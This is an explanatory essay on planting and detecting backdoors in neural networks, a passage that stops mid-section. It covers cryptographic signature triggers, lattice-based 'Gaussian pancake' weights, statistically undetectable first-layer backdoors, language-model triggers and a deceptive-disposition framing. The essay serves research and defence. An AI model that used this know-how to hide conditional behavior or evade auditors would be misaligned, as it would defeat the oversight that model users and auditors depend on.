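# Can a neural network hide a conditional behavior without leaving a detectable trace?

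## What it means to hide a behavior and what it means to detect one

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its weights are numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit example data. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the network becomes a fixed function f, so the same input x always yields the same output f(x) or, in a language model, the same probabilities over possible continuations. The weights completely determine what the network will do on every possible input, but nobody can work out all of that behavior by inspecting the weights or testing every input, because there may be billions of weights and there are far too many possible inputs.

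A neural network can behave one way on almost all inputs and another way on a small fraction of them. A conditional behavior is one that a network shows only when its input meets some condition. A backdoor is a conditional behavior that someone planted on purpose, and its trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that switches it on. The trainer is whoever produces the network and could have planted a backdoor. The auditor is whoever examines the network to decide whether it contains a hidden conditional behavior.

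For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a rule with two branches:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

In their simplest case, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the model reads as five tokens (the word fragments that language models take as input), and the target behavior is a fixed hateful sentence. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network in 2013 and lists later designs with other kinds of trigger. In some, the trigger consists of small strings scattered over a conversation. In others, it is fine-tuning (training an existing network further on new data), which is hardly an input.

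A trigger can also differ from one input to the next. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers the network but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can get any application approved by altering a few bits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The paper's formal definition has three procedures. Train is honest training. Backdoor is an alternative training procedure that returns a network together with a key. Activate takes an input and the key and returns a nearby input that the network classifies the opposite way.

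Conditional behaviors can also arise without anyone choosing a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient, which made up 20% of the data. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the time. The researchers chose the poisoned recipes, but they didn't train the model to give bad advice on other topics related to fish or the sea. An attacker who plants a backdoor can pick a rare trigger and try to make the weights look ordinary. No one is trying to conceal a learned conditional behavior, but its trigger is unknown. A deceptive disposition,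 meaning a learned tendency to behave well under observation and differently when an opportunity arises, would be a learned conditional behavior.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

The bank in the loan example can check its network's accuracy on a sample of past applications, and the network will pass. But a random sample is poor evidence of how the network behaves on inputs that rarely appear in it.

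Suppose that one random test sets off the behavior with probability p. Then N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a behavior appears with probability p on each test, an auditor needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When p is 1 in 10,000, a thousand tests have only about a 9.5% chance of revealing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. The same behavior would occur around 100,000 times in a billion queries.

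Jones and colleagues let each query have its own probability p_i, which turns the formula into one minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). Most of the risk then comes from the few queries with the largest p_i, and they could often use the ten highest-scoring test queries to forecast how bad the worst query in a much larger set would be. But the forecast extrapolates from the upper tail of the test scores, and a trigger that does nothing until it is complete would give no partial signal there.

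A planted trigger can make p extremely small. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^5 five-token phrases, or about 3.1 × 10^23. If the trigger is one of them, a phrase drawn uniformly at random matches it with a probability of about 3 in 10^24. An auditor who tried a billion random phrases a day for a year would have roughly one chance in a trillion of finding the trigger.

That figure is a worst case, because real backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that these frequently worked. In a small model from Google's Gemma family, a single token of the five set off the behavior about half the time. If one specific token were always enough, about one in 10,000 random five-token phrases would contain it, and a few tens of thousands of tests would very likely find it. The difficulty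 of finding a backdoor by random testing therefore depends on how well the trainer kept the network from responding to phrases close to the trigger.

The auditor can also sample text from the model, hoping that fragments of the planted training data surface. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 free-running samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter had anything to do with it. That rate is far better than 3 in 10^24, but an auditor who did not know what to look for could easily miss the one sample, which stood out only once the researchers scored the samples by comparison with another model.

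### What the auditor has and what a trace might be

How much an auditor can find depends on what the auditor holds. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the network, and other work adds material from outside it:

- average statistics only, such as the network's mean error on a body of data;
- black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs;
- white-box access, where the auditor sees the full network, including every weight;
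- the training data, an earlier version of the network, or other networks known to be clean.

White-box access includes everything that black-box access offers, since an auditor with the weights can also run the network. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested the weights and the outputs separately in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, because a network that passes one kind of test may fail the other. It also matters what the auditor has besides the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to work from the model's files alone, with no training data and no second model, as someone who downloads a model from a public repository would have to. A company auditing its own model would normally have much more.

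A trace is any difference an auditor can measure between networks that contain the conditional behavior and networks that do not. The most obvious candidate is lost accuracy, though the fish-recipe model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthful answers. Another is used capacity, because a network has finitely many weights and a rule stored in them might leave less room for everything else. A third is a change in the statistics of the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even their very well hidden backdoor makes the sum of the squared weights in the first layer slightly smaller, on average, than in networks without it.

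Activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, may also carry a trace, and so may the outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger makes a model's output less varied, and that their backdoored models readily reproduced the training examples that had planted the behavior. Many traces in activations appear only while the trigger is in the input, so an auditor who does not have the trigger may never see them.

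### Detection as a hypothesis test

A measurement of a network is suspicious only in comparison with a reference distribution, the range of clean networks that the auditor uses as a baseline. Detection is therefore a hypothesis test of whether the network came from the clean distribution or the backdoored one.

Whether a test flags a model can depend on which clean models set its threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that scores the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights and flags any model that scores above a threshold, the highest score among held-out clean models. The test flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights), which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. These false alarms occurred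 because the two models differed from the clean models used to set the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a size typical of clean models cut the false alarms from two models in six to none.

The distinguishing advantage of a test is the rate at which it flags backdoored networks minus the rate at which it flags clean ones. A test that flags every network, or none, has an advantage of zero. The total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and clean networks is the largest advantage any test can have, however much computing it uses. It equals half the sum, over all possible networks, of the absolute difference between a network's probabilities under the two distributions.

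For a small example, suppose that the only thing that varies between networks is some weight statistic, which can be low, medium or high.

| Value of the statistic | Clean networks | Backdoored networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

The total variation distance is half of 20 points, or 0.1. A test that flags every low value catches 30% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flags 20% of the clean ones, an advantage of 0.1, and no test has a larger advantage. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use the standard result that, when clean and backdoored cases are equally likely, the best test errs with probability one half minus half the total variation distance. Here that is 45%, barely better than a coin toss.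 An accuracy check is also a test, so the distance limits what it can show. Bogdanov and colleagues note that if honest training gives 99% accuracy and the total variation distance is ε, the backdoored network's accuracy is at least 99% − ε.

A detector with a large advantage can still raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a detector for LoRAs, small add-on weight files that adapt an image generator. The detector flags 96.55% of backdoored files and 10.95% of clean ones, an advantage of almost 86 points. Yet if 100 files in a collection of 10,000 carried a backdoor, it would raise about 97 correct alarms and nearly 1,100 false ones. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all papers on defenses omit the false alarm rate on clean models.

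Pichler and colleagues also prove a stricter limit on auditors who do not know the attacker's method, even if those auditors have the entire training set and know exactly what clean data looks like. If data points can take infinitely many values, no detector can guarantee a better error rate than guessing against every possible way of poisoning the data. If the number of possible values is finite, the guarantee requires enormous training sets. For an error rate of 10% on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the minimum is 10^942 examples. This rules out a universal detector that assumes nothing about the backdoor. But it is a worst case over all attackers and all kinds of clean data, and they accept that detection works in particular settings.

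A backdoor is statistically undetectable when the total variation distance is close to zero, so that no test works well even with unlimited computing power. It is computationally undetectable when no polynomial-time test has more than a tiny advantage. A polynomial-time test is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. In the computational case, the two distributions may differ greatly, and an auditor with unlimited time could easily tell them apart. The backdoor stays hidden because the search would take too long. A claim of computational undetectability always depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a given mathematical problem has no efficient algorithm.

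Papers differ on how small the advantage must be. Goldwasser and colleagues require it to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 over any power of n. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that 1/2^n is negligible by this standard, while 1/n^10 is not. Bogdanov and colleagues require only that the total variation distance tend to zero. The advantage can therefore shrink more slowly, but the guarantee holds against every test, regardless of running time.

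### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Can an auditor detect the backdoor?" can mean at least four things:

1. Does this network have a backdoor?
2. What is the trigger?
3. Is this particular input a trigger?
4. Can the auditor remove the backdoor?

Finding a trigger that works usually shows that a network has a backdoor, but a scanner can fail to find the trigger of a working backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) includes two models whose backdoors fired every time the trigger appeared, yet a trigger-reconstruction scanner extracted nothing from either. A scanner can also list the true trigger among its candidates without giving an auditor grounds to call the file backdoored. For one type of attack, TokenScanner flagged only 80% of the backdoored files but placed the true trigger among its top five candidates 98% of the time.

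The two questions are completely separate for Bogdanov and colleagues' networks. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find an input change that does what the trainer's secret key does. But honestly trained networks of the same design also contain such changes, so finding one would not show that anyone planted it.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an auditor that receives a network and one input and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. They concentrate on this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that it can be infeasible to tell whether a network has a backdoor at all. Checking a single input is easier in one respect, because the auditor doesn't have to search for the trigger, but the check comes late, when the network is already in use.

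Finally, it may be possible to remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that averages a network's outputs over many slightly noisy copies of an input. This cancels any backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, so the auditor does not need to know whether the network has one. However, the auditor must know roughly how large those changes can be, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for it. Detecting a backdoor also does not guarantee that it can be removed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models that switch from English to French or German on a trigger. It reports internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

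### Three positions

One view is that, under standard hardness assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test reveals and, in some kinds of network, one that no test can reliably reveal, efficient or not. A second view is that hiding leaves traces in practice, because the backdoors people put into working models disturb the weights, activations or outputs enough for an auditor to find them. A third is that the answer depends on the kind of function the network computes and on what is available to the auditor.

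## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For years, researchers published backdoor attacks on neural networks, others published scanners that caught them, and new attacks then avoided those scanners. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that this cycle would continue as long as "undetectable" had no precise meaning. They took a definition from cryptography and proved that, under standard hardness assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient test can find it by querying the classifier. For two simple kinds of network, no efficient test can find the backdoor even with access to every weight and all the training data.

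### The definition

The 2022 paper calls the training company in the loan example Snoogle. After delivering the network, Snoogle could secretly sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells loan applicants which few digits of their application to change. The bank wants to rule this out before using the network.

The formal definitions of Train, Backdoor and Activate apply to classifiers with two outputs, +1 and −1 (say, approve and refuse). Train returns a classifier h, and Backdoor returns a classifier h* with its key. Both learn from labeled examples drawn from the same distribution D, and both take a security parameter n, which sets how hard the backdoor should be to find. Activate must turn an input x into an x′, within a fixed distance of x, for which h*(x′) = −h*(x).

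The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D and every polynomial-time test A, the distinguishing advantage

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h*) = 1]|

is negligible in n. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on A's access.

The reference distribution here consists of the classifiers that Train returns. The definition doesn't require them to be accurate, but if they are, the backdoored ones must be too, so triggers must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

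### A trigger that contains a digital signature

In a digital signature scheme, a signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a string σ is a valid signature on a message. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and the existence of these functions is the minimal assumption in cryptography.

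Goldwasser and colleagues treat part of the classifier's input as a possible signature. They split each input into its main content w, a single bit y and a block σ of n bits. In a loan application, y and σ could sit in digits that hardly matter. The backdoored classifier is

h*(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Snoogle keeps the signing key. To get an application approved, it sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. These edits change at most n + 1 bits.

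h* and h agree on every input without a valid signature. Only Snoogle can sign, so an auditor who found even one input on which they differ would have forged a signature. Any efficient way to tell the two classifiers apart by querying them would therefore also be an efficient way to forge signatures. It follows that if unforgeable signature schemes exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and also non-replicable, a property explained below.

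The backdoored language models in the previous section often responded to fragments of their triggers, which made random testing far more promising. A signature check does not have this weakness, because a signature scheme is secure only if no efficient search can find a valid signature.

The weights, however, have to contain the verification procedure, which runs alongside the original classifier, and a switch that lets it take over the output. A loan classifier without a backdoor would not need to check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the procedure, and they concede that someone who reads the network may work out that it has a backdoor.

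But reading the weights doesn't let the auditor use the backdoor, because the network contains only the public verification key. Even if the auditor has the full description of h* and is certain it has a backdoor, no efficient procedure can find a trigger, an input on which h* and h differ.

The paper also sketches a less conspicuous checker. For one signature scheme built on lattice problems (explained below), a four-layer network can verify signatures, so adding the check to a network with at least four layers does not make it deeper. The result looks more like an ordinarily trained network, but Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone with the weights. Later work tried to hide the checker with program obfuscation.

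Suppose the bank catches a hundred of Snoogle's customers and obtains the original and altered versions of each application. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples don't help the bank, or anyone else, make a new one. The formal definition compares two efficient observers. One may request the altered version of any input it chooses, as many times as its running time allows. The other sees only the network. For every observer with the examples, there must be one without them that is almost as good at finding a new pair of nearby inputs with different outputs. The definition has to be comparative because many honestly trained classifiers also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small, deliberate change pushes into the wrong class.

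A simpler backdoor in the same paper lacks this property. The network checks whether the input matches a secret pattern of n bits instead of checking a signature. A given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2^−n, so blind testing has almost no chance of finding the backdoor when n is large. But anyone who reads the pattern in the weights, or infers it from enough altered inputs, can use the backdoor from then on. With signatures, each trigger works for only one application, so Snoogle's customers can't resell the service, and the bank can't use a trigger it has caught to generate others.

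### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

To fool an auditor who reads the weights, a trainer can't add any visible machinery. Goldwasser and colleagues get around this by choosing a network in which most of the weights are supposed to be random. The training method, random Fourier features, comes from a 2007 paper by Rahimi and Recht. The classifier has one hidden layer of m units:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

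The inner product ⟨g_i, x⟩ multiplies the matching entries of g_i and x and adds the results. Each g_i consists of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each of the d inputs (written N(0, I_d)). Each b_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Training keeps the g_i and b_i fixed and fits only the output weights w_i.

The dishonest trainer follows this procedure faithfully on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draws. Each g_i still looks like a list of normal draws, but its inner product with a secret vector s, the backdoor key, falls extremely close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds s to the input. This shifts every cosine by some whole number of turns plus a half, and for any whole number k,

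cos(θ + 2π(k + ½)) = −cos θ.

Every hidden unit changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. No part of the network checks for a trigger, so an auditor who reads the weights won't find a suspicious circuit.

The auditor could still try to notice that the g_i are not honest draws. What stands in the way is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z) and must decide which of two sources produced them. In both cases, y is a vector of d standard normal draws. In the null case, z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the CLWE case,

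z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction (a vector of length 1), γ is at least 2√d, and e is a small normal error with standard deviation β. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. If z were not cut down in this way, ordinary linear regression would quickly reveal u. Because it is, z wraps around many times as y moves along u, and it looks uniform to anyone who doesn't know the direction.

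Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors. Cryptographers believe that finding these vectors is hard in high dimensions, even for quantum computers, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on that assumption. Because the proof covers the worst case, a solver that worked only on typical CLWE samples would be enough to find such vectors in even the hardest lattices.

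The vectors y whose z lies very close to ½ form thin, evenly spaced bands perpendicular to u, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The dishonest trainer draws the g_i from this distribution and uses s = γu as the key. In 100 dimensions, γ is at least 20, which puts at least 20 bands within one standard deviation. Projected onto almost any direction other than u, the vectors look normally distributed.

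The actual construction confines the bands to a small random subset of the inputs and draws the other weights as honest training would, so activating the backdoor changes only a few inputs. For any data distribution and any whole number c, there is a backdoor for random Fourier features that changes at most d^(1/c) of the d inputs, by a total distance of 2d^(1/(2c)). It is white-box undetectable if at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. With a million inputs and c = 3, activation changes at most 100 of them. Changing so few inputs weakens the security guarantee, though, because the proof then relies on a CLWE problem in only 100 dimensions.

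If an efficient test could tell backdoored networks from honest ones, it could also be used to solve CLWE, and with it the lattice problems. Given a batch of vectors that are either normal draws or pancakes, one could use them as the g_i, carry out the rest of the training, and run the test on the finished network. The network is backdoored exactly when the vectors are pancakes, so the test would reveal which kind they are. The argument holds for any efficient way of fitting the output weights, including methods meant to make the classifier robust, because the rest of the training is identical in both cases.

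The guarantee also holds if the trainer discloses the random draws along with the network and the data. A bank would therefore need proof that the random numbers were generated honestly, as well as proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data. Cryptography has a precedent in Dual EC DRBG, a standardized random number generator that turned out to have a backdoor.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The altered input minus the original is always the key, s, so anyone who sees a single pair can use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable in an ordinary training procedure.

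### The parallel result for ReLU networks

The same approach works for a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The honest network again draws every g_i from N(0, I_d). It averages its hidden units and compares the average with a threshold τ fitted to the data:

h(x) = sign( (1/m) Σ ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩) − τ )

This time the dishonest trainer gives the weights slightly too much variance in one secret direction. Spotting that is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis, or Sparse PCA. A solver receives a batch of vectors and must decide whether they came from

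N(0, I_d) or N(0, I_d + θνν^T).

Under the honest distribution, the variance is 1 in every direction. The alternative distribution has what statisticians call a spiked covariance. The term θνν^T, where ν is a secret vector of length 1 with only k nonzero entries, raises the variance along ν to 1 + θ and leaves it at 1 in all perpendicular directions.

Goldwasser and colleagues set k = d^α, with α at most ½, and use about as many hidden units as inputs. They derive the hardness of Sparse PCA from the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a random graph where each pair of nodes is linked with probability ½. Someone may then also link every pair within a secret group of nodes. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether this happened if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes.

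The spike must also be weak enough to avoid detection. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that detection from t vectors is infeasible when θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t). When t is close to d, the spike can have constant size if the secret direction involves √d inputs, but it must be weaker if the direction is sparser. This assumption also gives a weaker guarantee than the cryptographic definition, because it only requires the advantage of an efficient test to tend to zero.

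To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds λν to the input, with λ greater than 1/θ. The average ReLU output for a normal variable with standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so a larger spread raises the average above the threshold. The backdoor can only change an output from −1 to +1. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result for inputs of length 1, where activation changes at most k entries by a total distance of λ, and they give only an outline of the proof.

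Much of the backdoor's effect does not depend on the secret. Suppose that θ = 0.5, λ = 3, and the input is at right angles to ν. Activating the backdoor then raises the average from about 0.40 to about 1.52. Adding the same vector in an honest network would raise it to about 1.26, because longer inputs produce larger outputs. The example shows that extra variance in the weights can go unnoticed, but the key holder gains only a modest advantage over someone who feeds the network longer inputs.

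### Why spectral tests fail on these networks

Many practical detectors are spectral, meaning they look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies more than it should. Tran, Li and Madry showed in 2018 that poisoned training examples tend to leave such a direction in a network's activations. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as a sign that a trainer who corrupts the training data will probably get caught, and their own white-box backdoors do not alter the data.

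"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes no experiments with spectral detectors. Such experiments weren't necessary, because every practical spectral test runs in polynomial time. Any polynomial-time test that detected these backdoors, including one nobody has invented yet, could be used to solve CLWE or the planted clique problem, which are both believed to be hard.

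Measuring variance does not expose the backdoor in the Fourier case, because the bands are evenly spaced and the share of vectors in each follows the bell curve. This makes the variance along u almost exactly 1, as it is for honest draws. In the ReLU case, the variance along ν is higher. But the number of vectors is similar to the number of dimensions, so chance alone produces many directions with above-average variance, and a weak spike does not stand out among them.

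Goldwasser and colleagues add some evidence that doesn't depend on lattices. Earlier work had proved that, for problems closely related to the pancakes, any algorithm that can only estimate averages over the samples needs more than polynomial effort. But an auditor with unlimited computing power could find the bands from a modest number of samples by trying one direction after another, so these backdoors are computationally but not statistically undetectable.

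### What the theorems leave out

The white-box theorems cover classifiers with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and remain untrained. Most networks in use have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights would survive ordinary training. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the proofs also need a known distribution of honest weights to compare against, which a pretrained model doesn't come with. Deep and pretrained networks therefore need different constructions. The Fourier theorem also requires that the weighted sum not be too close to zero on the inputs to be flipped.

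How a backdoor enters the network also matters. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if a backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that defines the trigger by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. The result does not cover the 2022 constructions, which enter through the random draws or directly through the weights. It also does not help an auditor who has no examples of the trigger rule.

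A more serious objection is that the Fourier backdoor may give its owner little advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that activating the backdoor requires a far smaller change to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The same method must work about equally well on honest random Fourier networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Snoogle's customers could therefore have manipulated an honestly trained network of this kind without Snoogle's help.

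This leaves the undetectability proof intact but weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier that looks just as robust but has an adversarial example near every input. Nobody could then certify robustness by examining the finished network. The argument is valid, but it doesn't apply to random Fourier features, because classifiers trained that way are not robust. For a training method that does produce robust classifiers, the signature construction still provides a backdoor, but one that is undetectable only to auditors who cannot read the weights.

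### An implementation of the Fourier backdoor

In September 2026 Collins and colleagues published a working version in Python, using only standard numerical libraries. Their main experiment had 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units, 6,000 training examples and a key that changed 10 of the inputs. On clean examples, the backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time and one without a backdoor 68.4%. Adding the key flipped the backdoored classifier's answer on 86.9% of examples. Adding a random fake key flipped it on 48.9%, about what chance would give.

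The theorem guarantees a flip on every suitable input, so they looked for the cause of the shortfall. Their code had allowed the inner products with the key to differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. Their bound on the combined error across 1,200 hidden units was 3.46, too large to ensure that the weighted sum would change sign. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 cut the bound to about 0.035. The flip rate rose to 99.8% with one way of drawing the weights and 99.9% with another, while fake keys still did no better than chance.

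Collins and colleagues then compared the backdoored network with an honest one in six ways.

| What they compared | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the weights against a normal distribution | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk test of whether the weights are normal | p = 0.178 |
| Spectral test for eigenvalues outside the range expected of random weights | none found |
| Distribution of output scores | p = 0.081 |
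| Share of positive predictions | p = 0.737 |
| Shape of the confidence margins | p = 0.306 |

After the change in tolerance, there was still no detectable difference (p < 0.05) in any of the six comparisons. Collins and colleagues also varied the share of inputs that the key touched, from about 8% to 50%, over ten settings. They expected a less sparse key might be easier to detect, but the differences did not grow. With the tighter tolerance, the flip rate was at least 99.9% in every setting.

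These tests are weaker evidence than they may seem. To check the tests' sensitivity, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of honest networks and again found no significant differences. This shows only that the tests rarely raise false alarms. Showing that they can detect a real difference would require running them on a network with a known flaw. The tests for normally distributed weights are also poorly suited, since the bands are barely visible in individual weights. Detection is trivial with the key. For one of their two ways of drawing the weights, Collins and colleagues found that essentially all the inner products with the key were close to a half-integer, while only about 20% of honest draws would come that close.

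An experiment of this size also could not test the hardness assumption. The theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows, and a key that touches 10 inputs corresponds to a CLWE problem in 10 dimensions. Collins and colleagues warn against treating such sizes as secure. They did not try to solve CLWE or search for the backdoor with queries chosen in response to earlier answers. Their experiment does show that someone with ordinary scientific computing skills can plant the backdoor without cryptographic software.

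They also mention a trace outside the network. Every use of the backdoor adds the same vector to an input, so a bank that kept its records might notice the same offset in the applications of unrelated customers, even if the network passed every inspection.

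## Extending the result to deep, pretrained and language models

Three groups have since extended the white-box result of 2022 beyond networks with one hidden layer, each using a different kind of clean network for comparison. Bogdanov and colleagues use deep networks whose random first layer is never trained. Choudhary and colleagues use pretrained image classifiers with added noise. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues use networks that a cryptographic procedure has made unreadable.

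### A backdoor in the first layer of a deep network

The backdoor that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa published in July 2026 is statistically undetectable, whereas the 2022 backdoors were only computationally so. The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, whose entries are independent standard normal draws. Since m is much smaller than n, this compresses n input numbers into m. Training leaves A unchanged.
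- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that there is both an upper and a lower limit on how much they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression is a common way to shrink data because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The inputs must be whole numbers, because if they could be real numbers, anyone could use linear algebra to find a change that A maps to exactly zero. The limits on the later layers ensure that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs were already nearly equal after the first layer.

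The backdoor key is a secret vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds z to the input x. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, and the trainer has made Az almost zero, the first layer sends x and x + z to almost the same point. The later layers can't increase the remaining difference by much, so the two outputs are nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues call this a collision.

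They measure how much the key is worth by the backdoor's strength:

strength = (smallest output distance that an efficient attacker can reach without the key) / (largest output distance with the key)

An attacker without the key may choose any two different inputs, while the key has to work on every input. A strength above 1 means the key lets its owner do something nobody else can.

The theorem has two parts. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and this part needs no hardness assumption. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, the strength is at least about

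2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β is the ratio between the upper and lower stretching limits of the later layers. Compressing the input more therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

With 10,000 inputs and m = 100, the formula gives a strength of about 10^27, ignoring constants and β. Depth reduces this guaranteed strength, although Vafa (2026) describes the result as having "no hard depth constraint" in the April lecture slides *Backdoors in ML*. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, commonly to a hundredth of their size. At that setting, each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100, so about 13 layers could cancel the whole factor of 10^27.

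Numerical precision is another limit. In an honest network of this size, adding a random vector of +1s and −1s typically changes each of the m compressed numbers by about 100. Adding the key instead would change each by only about 10^−28. To achieve that, the trainer would need about a hundred bits per weight, and networks usually store 32 or fewer.

### Why the number of possible keys matters

The trainer chooses z first and then draws each row of A from the normal distribution, on the condition that the row's inner product with z is tiny. This changes the distribution of A. Each matrix A has some number N(A) of sign vectors that it maps close enough to zero to serve as keys. A matrix with many keys can arise from many choices of z, so it comes up more often than it would in honest training. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this procedure multiplies each matrix's honest probability by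 a factor exactly proportional to N(A).

Suppose that half of all honest matrices had 90 solutions and the other half had 110. The trainer's procedure would produce the first kind 45% of the time and the second kind 55%, which gives a total variation distance of 0.05. If every matrix had exactly 100 solutions, the two distributions would be identical and no test could detect the planting.

The proof therefore has to show that N(A) varies little from one matrix to another. Some cryptographic functions based on number theory are so symmetric that the number of solutions never varies, and planting a key in them leaves no trace. A neural network computes with real numbers and sends nearby inputs to nearby outputs, which makes the number of solutions vary. Bogdanov and colleagues found that most of this variation comes from pairs of sign vectors that are almost perpendicular. Each such pair is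 only weakly correlated, but there are an enormous number of them.

The count also limits how exact a collision the trainer can plant. On a scale where a random sign vector scores about 1, honest matrices contain solutions that score as low as about 2^(−n/m), but the best known efficient algorithm only gets down to about √(m/n). In the example with 10,000 inputs, these figures are about 10^−30 and 0.1. The key scores between these two values, where solutions exist but no known algorithm finds them efficiently.

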